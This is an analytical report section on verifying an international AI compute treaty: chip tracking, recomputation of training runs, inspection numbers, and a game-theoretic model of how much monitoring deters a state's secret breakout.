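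On-site inspections can reveal military work in the same building or how a company lays out its clusters. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes them as established but invasive, and video inspection as relatively invasive only during setup. It also discusses asking owners, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner who can do so probably still has the rest, and foreign inspectors don't have to enter the building.

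A list of data centres and their chips would show where valuable targets are. Baker and colleagues consider it less sensitive than a declaration of models and methods. Citing Mauricio Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), they point out that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They would rely on deterrence and physical protection to keep the data centres safe. The precedent is imperfect because both superpowers also had submarines that the other could not easily find, while a country that declares all its chips has no hidden reserve. However, satellites can already see the largest data centres, so a declaration would mostly add the locations of smaller ones and the number of chips at each site, large or small.

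A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. If a server receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 km from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart worry most that somebody could extract the key and let another device answer in the chip's place.

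### Checking that the list is complete

Sampling from a list can't reveal chips that were never on it. Scher and Thiergart propose looking for unlisted chips mainly by tracking chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Baker's 2023 study had already suggested that governments could monitor chip production much as the IAEA monitors nuclear fuel, for example with continuous video of the key machines.

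The nuclear comparison is weaker once a chip goes missing. Scher and Thiergart warn that a lost chip has no distinctive physical trace and looks like any other computer from a distance. They expect training to spread across many sites, each too small to attract attention. They therefore emphasise tracking chips over finding secret data centres, though they think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. In the MIRI draft, written a year later, Scher and others are more optimistic about finding smaller sites.

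The largest gap is the stock of chips already sold, because nobody kept a central record of where they went. Scher and Thiergart expect new laws and the small number of manufacturers to help governments locate "a significant fraction" of them, a much more cautious estimate than Plan A's 98.5%.

### Recording and recomputing a training run

Inspectors who find a chip still don't know what it has computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to find out afterwards, and much of the later work builds on it.

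A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of its parameters, and the slice changes with every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software copies this slice at random moments. The owner keeps the copy, while the chip records only a hash, a short code computed from it. Nobody can recover the parameters from the hash, but a different slice would almost certainly produce a different hash, so the owner can't substitute another one later.

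The owner also keeps a transcript of the run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints (complete copies of the model saved at intervals). When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that leads to it. A truthful transcript shows how much compute the run took and what data it used.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Inspectors instead choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They start from the earlier one, train on the recorded data, and compare the result with the later one. If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ the recomputed one, they accept the segment when

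‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of parameters and ε is a small allowance for random errors in the hardware.

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and inspectors recompute 20 of them, which uses about 2% of the original compute. They will find at least one false segment 88% of the time if a tenth of the segments are false, but only 2% of the time if just one is. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that use less compute and that inspectors can apply to every segment, such as checking each checkpoint for memorization of the data just used to train it.

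### How many chips to inspect

Random sampling also limits how many chips inspectors have to examine. Let C be the number of chips a country has declared and n the number that took part in a forbidden run. Each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and the run lasts T days beyond the point where it crosses the limit. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

q = (n/C) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

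To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to examine at least

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips.

Suppose China declares 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and a run passes MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and continues on 386 chips for another 30 days, long enough to do another 10²⁴ FLOP at full rated speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 386 chips hold evidence by the end, so q, the share of declared chips that hold evidence, is about 0.03%. Inspectors would need to check about 7,500 chips a month, or 92,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 92 inspectors would be enough. If the US declared 12 million H100-equivalents, it would need to admit about 920 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

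Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A limit ten times higher would need roughly a tenth as many inspections. A violator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to find those chips. These figures apply to runs that reach twice the limit, since only snapshots taken after a run crosses the limit prove a violation. Catching smaller runs takes more inspections.

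### Where the recorded evidence can fail

The transcript is the weak point. Shavit knew of no efficient method that provably prevents an owner from faking one, and other researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the test. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed such methods as nascent.

Inspectors can make a transcript harder to fake by having the owner record a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. But Shavit saw no obvious way to do this when a model generates its own data during training, as is common in reinforcement learning. This limitation is serious if pretraining takes as little compute as SemiAnalysis estimates, because the checks that researchers understand best would then cover only a small part of what developers do.

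People also use AI chips to forecast the weather and run physics simulations, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell such work from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, and his guarantee would cover only the rest. Governments would probably want to exempt military computing too. If the US exempted 1% of 12 million chips, those 120,000 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half hours at full rated speed. Even an exemption that small would be tolerable only if the limit were much higher.

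### Letting inspectors test what they cannot see

A training transcript contains the model, the data and the training method, so Shavit would give inspectors only hashes of it. The recomputation would take place in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection. The owner would bring the real files, the cluster would confirm that they match the hashes, and inspectors would learn only whether the run passed.

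Baker and colleagues describe how both sides might come to trust a cluster used to verify training runs by recomputation. The inspectors would supply the chips and guard them against tampering. The inspected country would control the room around them, block radio signals, and search people on their way out. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". One difficulty is that recomputation works best on the same kind of chip as the original run. If a Chinese run used Huawei chips, American inspectors would have to trust Huawei hardware or have the code converted for chips they trust.

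If inspectors get 1,000 pass-or-fail answers a month, they receive at most 1,000 bits of information, or 125 bytes. A model with 235 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains almost four trillion bits, so stealing it this way would take more than 300 million years. Pass-or-fail answers protect training methods less well, because 125 bytes can hold a sentence describing a better method, and an inspector who suspects that a rival uses a certain method could design a test to confirm it.

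The inspected country could ask to read every test beforehand, but then it could design a forbidden run to pass them. Shavit prefers to keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. As a compromise, inspectors could disclose the tests after using them, which would at least expose an inspector who had used them to look for secrets.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues draw on published research and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely separate ways of checking compliance, which they call layers, rather than relying on Shavit's method alone. Each layer could in principle cover all four of the inspectors' tasks.

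One layer of verification uses security features built into AI chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could log the chip's work. Confidential Computing encrypts data so that only a program both sides have approved can use it. Several chip designers already offer or plan versions of this, but the current ones probably wouldn't withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, so the chips might have to be replaced. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, and replacing 15 million would cost $450 billion.

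Separate devices avoid some of this expense, since technicians can attach them to existing machines. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Tapping the links between chips would require companies to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Links between servers are easier to tap, but recording everything on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has a complete method for confirming from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The design is still schematic and does not address undeclared clusters.

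A third layer combines recomputed samples with sensor readings, such as the chips' power draw. If the declared runs account for nearly all the work the chips could have done, little capacity is left for a secret run. But a chip may do anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of the useful work it is capable of, and its power draw is an imperfect measure of how much it did. If the method left 5% of a 100,000-chip data centre's capacity unexplained, the equivalent of 5,000 chips at full rated speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days but would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁶.

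The other three layers depend on people. Employees could report violations to inspectors, reveal them by accident in interviews, or pass them to a foreign intelligence agency. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 300 people has a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it falls to 26%. A government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and AI systems that take over research work would let it make that team even smaller.

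| Layer | What it could expose | What reduces the exposure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Models, data and code | Approved programs that release only a result | Government hackers may defeat them |
| Network taps | Whatever passes along the cable | Jointly vetted devices with no outside connection | Nobody has fully solved the analysis |
| Power sensors and recomputed samples | How hard a site is working, and the run's transcript | Simple sensors and a sealed cluster | Wide margins of error and false transcripts |
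| Whistleblowers | Anything employees know | Private reports on a narrow set of questions | A small team may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Anything employees know | An agreed list of topics | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Anything the agency can reach | Only the inspected state's own security | Outsiders can't judge its coverage |

A tap or sensor might itself contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries agree on one simple design and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Inspectors entering a data centre would have an escort, as nuclear inspectors do.

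### What governments could use now

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least preparation, and site inspections need mainly political consent. Most other verification methods are years away. Scher and Thiergart thought that new chips with stronger security would take at least two years to develop, and that it would then take more than a year for them to make up most of the world's stock. They were more hopeful about adding a secure processor to existing chips and enclosing both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. They estimated that a version that only reports the chip's location would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

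Another favored proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might keep fast internal links but have an external link that is fast enough only to send answers to users, not to exchange the constant updates a large training run needs. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code. The limit would probably be less effective against reinforcement learning, which spends much of its compute generating answers.

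Baker and colleagues found a plausible response to every way of cheating they identified, but they expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and many of the tools it describes don't exist yet. Funding for these tools was small. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for add-on devices that enforce rules on chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware.

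Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. A treaty signed in a hurry would therefore have to be more intrusive than one that governments had spent three years preparing for. But a crisis that made governments want a treaty quickly would probably also make them more suspicious of each other's inspectors.

### What remains hardest to see

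An undeclared data centre needs chips, electricity and cooling equipment, so inspectors can look for gaps in suppliers' records and for heat in satellite images. A determined government could still build underground or disguise the site. Baker's 2023 study and later work both conclude that national intelligence is important for detecting violations, since the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from governments rather than from its own inspectors. The country with better intelligence would then be more confident in the treaty than its partner, and might have to reveal how it learned of a violation to prove it.

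Small runs are harder to detect than large ones. Baker and colleagues designed their system for runs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full rated speed for two months do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could also combine to do a large run. Consumer graphics cards are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, leaves them to later research.

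Research leaves even less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a state that runs forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster and then uses the results in a large declared run. Inspectors could check for this by looking for unfamiliar methods in declared runs or, if the treaty restricts AI-written training data, by testing for such data. But to recognise a new method, a reviewer has to know what it is, so looking for unfamiliar methods exposes the secret that the inspected company most wants to keep. Plan A's rule that companies publish their algorithms would remove much of that objection.

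A finished model is even harder to control, because anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Baker and colleagues think that, as chips and training methods improve, no verification system can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think its purpose is to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

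## Calculating how much monitoring deters cheating

No verification system is certain to catch cheating, so governments need to know how good a system must be to deter it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this for a pause in which a leader and a follower both stop improving their models but continue safety research. Gan compares what a state gains by cheating with the chance that its rival finds out before the response window closes. Gan's main conclusion is that this window shrinks during the pause even if both states comply, so monitoring that was good enough when the agreement was signed may be too weak two years later.

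### Why catching up takes twice as long as the lead

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows and nothing once it has caught up.

A simplified version of the model shows how quickly the follower catches up when the leader halts, with the gap measured in months of the leader's progress. Before the pause, the follower keeps pace with the leader, so it advances by one month's worth of progress each month, about 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Once the follower has halved the gap, diffusion supplies only 0.4 and its speed falls to 0.6. Near the end, almost all of its progress comes from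 its own research. The follower closes the first half of the gap in under four months and the second half in more than eight.

If a is the speed of the follower's own research, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and G the gap, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

With a = 0.203, δ = 0.133 and G = 6, this comes to 12 months. In the full model, research also speeds up as compute and capability grow, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

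Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing American companies. *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch a halted US. Gan worked backwards from these estimates to the share of progress that diffusion must supply, which nobody has measured. In the simplified version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%.

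### What each outcome is worth

Gan gives each state a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for full control over the strategic advantages of AI. The states share control equally if both pause or both race. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs a state 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. With the same letters as before, the four outcomes are worth:

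- mutual restraint: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- successful breakout: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- mutual racing: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- restraint while the rival advances: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state is better off by 1.5 if both hold back than if both race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of that, and savings on development for 0.6.

The leader first proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance secretly. If only one advances and the monitors discover it within the response window, the other state can restart its own development, which leaves both with R. If the monitors don't discover it in time, the cheater gets T and its rival gets S.

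### From a detection probability to a monitoring rate

Let q be the probability that the monitors catch a cheat in time. Cheating on a rival that complies is worth qR + (1 − q)T. A state has nothing to gain from it if

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%.

This fraction equals the minimum discount factor for repeated dealings. Monitors can miss two out of three violations and still deter cheating, because undetected cheating raises a state's payoff by only 0.7 compared with complying, while detected cheating lowers it by 1.5.

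Gan then turns this probability into a rate. Suppose that while a state is cheating, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, m must be at least

ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, monitors need an average of 0.032 findings a month to deter cheating. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to notice a breakout, but their chance of noticing it in the first 12 months is about one in three, which is enough to deter it.

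Monitoring costs each state 27 × m in the main example, so this level costs 0.86 and reduces the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 1.64. No state would pay more than 1.5, since beyond that it would be better off racing. The most that both would accept is therefore m = 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The least that deters equals the most they would pay when

0.383/w = 0.056, which gives w = 6.89 months.

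Gan calls this the critical window. If states have less time than this to respond to a breakout, the burden of any monitoring strong enough to deter one would outweigh the agreement's benefits.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that the stock of compute doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each state's research capacity doubles every year. A state that breaks out a year into the pause starts with twice the capacity it had when the pause began.

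The effect is easiest to see between two equal countries that learn nothing from each other. Suppose a secret programme launched on the first day would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead, while its research capacity grew from 1 to 2. A programme launched a year later would start with a capacity of 2 and complete the same amount of research by the time it reached 3, which takes 12 × log₂(3/2), or about 7.0 months. One launched after two years would only have to grow from 4 to 5, which takes about 3.9 months.

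For the follower in the main example the window shrinks more slowly, because diffusion doesn't speed up as compute grows.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
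| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window to respond falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two states would no longer agree to the monitoring they need. The visible gap between their models is still six months, as it was at the signing, whereas Powell's declining state can see its position getting worse.

A treaty that set a fixed deadline for detection would therefore become unsafe. Suppose it required inspectors to find any breakout within 12 months, the length of the window at the start. If the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors discovered it ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

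The result depends on how fast compute grows. If it doubled every three months, support would end at month 10.9. Plan A, whose pause is meant to last five years, assumes much slower growth. Forethought quotes a supplement to the plan in which the stock of compute grows by a factor of 10^0.1 to 10^0.3 a year (26% to 100%) from 2034 to 2040. In Gan's example, compute has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. That much growth would take nearly five years at the middle of Plan A's range and a little over three at the top. In this model, a treaty that stopped the growth of compute altogether would keep support from ending, which is a strong argument for limiting chip production as well as training runs.

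The forum post *AI breakout time*, published in September 2026, proposes a treaty that controls the window itself, modeled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The treaty would keep permitted AI two to three years away from AI that could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with a biological weapon. The margin is wide so that governments would still have at least a year if the estimate were wrong. If a better training method leaked, the authority in charge could order the strongest permitted models destroyed or lower the number of chips anyone may hold.

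This window runs until AI becomes dangerous, while Gan's runs until the follower overtakes the leader. The longer target would be hard to meet. The post predicts that, at current rates, AI will fully automate its own improvement within one to two years. It therefore proposes starting by destroying some of the best existing models, including GPT-6. Few American officials would find that easier to accept than a freeze.

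### What moves the end date

Each row of the table below changes one part of Gan's main example. The "window needed" is the critical window, which the response window must exceed.

| Change | Response window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.8 | Never supported |
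| Restarting takes one month | 11.0 | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.0 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace instead of 13% | 9.1 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| The same, at 42% | 7.6 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | 4.4 | 6.9 | Never supported |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 6.9 | Never supported |
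| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| Leader would have 55% of control after a race | 12.0 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.4 | 25.5 |

The latest possible breakout date in the model is 31.8 months into the proposed 36-month pause, because a later breakout would not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.

A one-month delay in restarting ends support about four months sooner, because the window shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month. A leader that had dismissed its researchers or rented out all its chips could easily lose a month or two.

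The follower's own research matters even more, and the main example seems to set it too low. It assumes 13% of the leader's pace, which under the model's square-root rule corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. ChinaTalk's figure for the leading developers was a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6%, which would give a quarter of the pace. That is close to the 27% row, where support ends at month 8.0 instead of 18.9.

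Less diffusion from the US to China can shorten or lengthen the time China needs to catch up with a halted leader, depending on the cause. The time is shorter if China learns less from the US because it does more research of its own, and longer if American companies protect their models better. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion, with the follower's own research unchanged, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might do, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

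When two countries are equal, one that secretly advances takes the lead at once, so no amount of monitoring can catch it before it is ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. The table shows that an agreement could start if a lead had to reach 12 months to be decisive, but not if six months were enough. Cheaper monitoring helps most with well-matched rivals. If monitoring cost half as much, even a follower with as much compute as the leader could join an agreement, because its 4.4-month window would exceed the 3.4 months needed.

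The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader, which is hard to defend because the leader's compute grows too. If the leader needs only 12 months of full-speed progress for a decisive breakout, the follower's time to respond falls to seven months a year into the pause, and support ends at month 12.4. Support still ends at month 18.9 if the leader must progress from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed.

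Matched safety research is the only addition to the treaty that Gan works out in detail. The follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the simulated risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause falls by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game gives 6.8%, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout becomes less tempting, and monitoring becomes worth more to both states. These changes in the game depend on applying a percentage from a simulation to an invented number, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

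### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The values of survival and control are invented, as Gan acknowledges, and so is the price of monitoring. Changing these values can move the date when support ends by many months. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas give C = 4.3, T = 6.4 and R = 2.2. The critical window rises to 8.9 months, and support ends at about month 11. The states have more to gain from restraint, but breakout becomes even more attractive. The speed of AI progress matters less. Doubling the time AI takes to go from automating programming to surpassing top experts moves the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

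The model treats the follower's breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen AI models, which is questionable even under the model's own assumptions. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months to restart, the follower gets ahead. But the leader restarts with far more research capacity and is still the first to surpass top human experts, at month 39.6. Breaking out therefore helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for instance in a cyberattack. If all that matters is who surpasses top human experts first, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the payoffs suggest.

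Forethought's estimate of how much Plan A's extra chips would speed up an intelligence explosion implies a much shorter window, perhaps two weeks by 2033. With Gan's payoffs and a two-week window, monitoring would have to cost about a fourteenth of the assumed price. Forethought's window is the time to superintelligence, however, rather than the time to overtake a rival. A government that accepted Forethought's estimate would not be much reassured by a year-long catch-up time.

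The benefits of a pause are also uncertain. In Gan's simulations, racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, and a 24-month mutual pause reduces this to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to surpass top human experts also ends the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the other programme runs to completion, the risk after the same pause is 79%, compared with 99% in a race. The simulated risks aren't direct inputs to the game, but a government would probably use similar estimates to decide what a pause is worth.

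Even with enough monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If the rival is racing, holding back at the start of the pause is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 0.6 = 0.73, while racing is worth 1.0. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that is sure its rival will comply is indifferent between cheating and complying, so the slightest doubt makes it race. Stronger monitoring lets a state comply despite some doubt. At 0.045 findings a month, which costs each state 1.2, a state will comply if it is at least 52% confident that its rival will. States that trust each other less need to spend more, but they can't spend more than 1.5.

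Even with the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a state that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time. A leader who misjudged the odds, or who valued control more than the rival assumed, might well try. To cut the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, the states would need 0.19 findings a month. That would cost each of them 5.2, more than twice the total value of mutual restraint. On these numbers, Baker and colleagues' six layers of evidence could offer that much protection only if they cost far less than Gan assumes.

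The monitoring price of 27 covers only resources such as inspectors and equipment, not the loss from any secrets that inspectors learn. The agreement can't start if the price is above 47, so lost secrets worth three quarters as much as the inspections would be enough to prevent it.

Gan's study is a working paper. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra under Gan's direction, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft. Gan checked the output and takes responsibility for it. The payoffs and the critical window are easy to verify by hand. The catch-up times come from the code, but a simplified hand calculation from the published inputs gives results within a tenth of a month of the figures for the start, month 12 and month 24. The choice of inputs is therefore a bigger concern than a possible error in the algebra.

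The game also covers only one round of decisions. If the states expected to renew the agreement many times, less monitoring might be enough.

### When the threat to restart is not believable

This calculation assumes that a state would respond to a breakout by restarting its own development. It would do so with the payoffs above, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But a government that expects a race to end in catastrophe may prefer to wait, even while its rival pulls ahead.

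If the risk in a race is 80%, as in Gan's simulation, rather than 40%, restarting is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth at least 0 if one country advancing is no more dangerous than two. The victim would rather wait, and its rival knows this. Monitoring then can't deter cheating, because getting caught has no consequences.

The pause gradually solves this problem, because safety research makes a later race easier to survive. In the simulation, the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the main example's price of monitoring, the threat can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4. For the first six months, the states would need some other reason to hold back.

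These risks come from AI Futures Project, which gave a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed "for the sake of example". Gan also tries 25%, at which a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 28% of the time. The threat to restart is then believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the states will pay for less monitoring. Support ends at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The main example, with its 40% risk, lies between these two cases but produces a much longer agreement than either, so the date of 18.9 months shouldn't be read as a cautious estimate.

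### What false alarms would do

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real monitors would sometimes mistake a large scientific simulation for training, or lose track of chips that someone had thrown away. The calculations that follow are not from Gan's paper. Suppose that monitors raise a false alarm with a probability of 1% each month. The chance of at least one in 24 months is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%.

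If any alarm restarts the race, there is about a one-in-five chance that a false alarm will end an agreement between two honest states within two years. This risk lowers each state's expected gain from the agreement from 1.5 to about 1.2, so they will pay for less monitoring. Even if false alarms made cheating no more tempting, the critical window would rise from 6.9 months to 8.8, and support would end before month 12.

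False alarms also weaken the threat to restart. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that China is cheating, and monitoring is at the minimum of 0.032 true findings a month. With false alarms included, a cheating China would set off alarms at a rate of about 0.042 a month and an honest China at a rate of 0.01. When an alarm sounds, the probability that China is cheating is

(0.1 × 0.042) / (0.1 × 0.042 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 32%.

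So the alarm is probably false. If China is cheating, restarting improves the American position by 0.4, from S to R, but if China is honest, restarting destroys a working agreement and worsens the American position by 1.5. The US should restart only if it is at least 1.5/1.9, or 79%, sure that China is cheating. At 32% it should wait. Chinese leaders could work this out too, so the 32% chance of detection would no longer deter them.

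Further alarms would raise Washington's confidence, but at this rate even a cheating China would set one off only about every two years. Alarms also become less credible as trust improves. If Washington put the chance of cheating at 5%, an alarm would have only an 18% chance of being true, and if deterrence worked perfectly, every alarm would be false. If the only penalty were restarting the race, enforcing the agreement would then require a government to end it over an alarm that it had good reason to disbelieve. Governments could avoid that choice if they could investigate an alarm within the response window, or if they had a milder penalty that they were willing to impose while still in doubt.

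## Responding to a suspected violation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for investigating complaints. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies that state and the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the US and China. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't convincing, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site.

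An accused state that used all the time allowed could keep inspectors out for six days, plus however long the Council deliberated. Two thousand H100s running at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in slightly less than six days. The state could therefore start a forbidden run when the complaint arrived and finish it before the inspectors came. It could also erase its records and copy its models. The draft lets foreign officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but only during the last 24 hours, and a model with 235 billion parameters fits on a drive the size of a phone.

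The Council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the US could block one in the US. The Soviet Union's veto in the UN Security Council protected its biological weapons programme in the same way. An accuser that cannot get an inspection may turn to its own intelligence agencies, and then to measures that the Council doesn't control.

Acting too quickly can harm a country that has not cheated. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and activate plans for sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. China might then retaliate. In the earlier false-alarm example, an alarm had a 32% chance of being true, and restarting the race made sense only if that chance was above 79%. To raise it from 32%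 to 79%, an investigation would have to find evidence about eight times as likely if China was cheating as if it was honest.

Even a proven violation may not deserve a serious response. A developer that exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by a tenth because it misjudged a run has broken the treaty, but its model is weaker than many that anyone can download. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a much more serious violation. If the treaty sets the same penalty for both, governments will either overreact to the accidental one or get used to ignoring violations.

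### Choosing a response

The confidence that a government needs before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost it. Let h be the harm that a response does to the state using it if the accused is innocent, and g what that state gains if the accused is guilty. Responding pays if the probability of guilt is above

h / (h + g).

With Gan's payoffs, the threshold for restarting the race is a 79% chance that China is guilty. Suppose that holding back a month's chip shipments lowers the US payoff by 0.05 if China is innocent, through lost sales and ill will, and raises it by 0.2 if China is guilty. The threshold for holding back shipments is then 20%, so an alarm with a 32% chance of being true is enough to justify doing so.

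| Response | How soon it takes effect | Cost to the state using it | Can it be undone? | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming its own training | Months, and longer if researchers have left | Loses the benefits of the treaty | Runs can stop, but new models remain | Low at first, then rising |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade | Yes | Low |
| Cutting chip supply | At once for new chips, but old ones keep working | Lost sales, and a boost to rival chipmakers | Mostly | Low |
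| Jointly held controls over hardware | Up to a week, on chips that have them | Its own chips are open to the same treatment | Yes | Moderate, if vital services stop |
| Sabotage | Days if access is ready, otherwise months | Reveals secret access and invites imitation | Hardware can be replaced, at a price | Considerable |
| Force | Hours or days | Deaths and retaliation | No | High |

Severe economic sanctions are a familiar starting point, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find few concrete enforcement proposals that would sway a major power. A government that expects a decisive advantage within a year has little reason to fear sanctions that take two years to hurt. Cutting off the chip supply works faster, but that option is mainly available to the United States. China's nearest equivalent is withholding the rare earth minerals that foreign manufacturers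 need.

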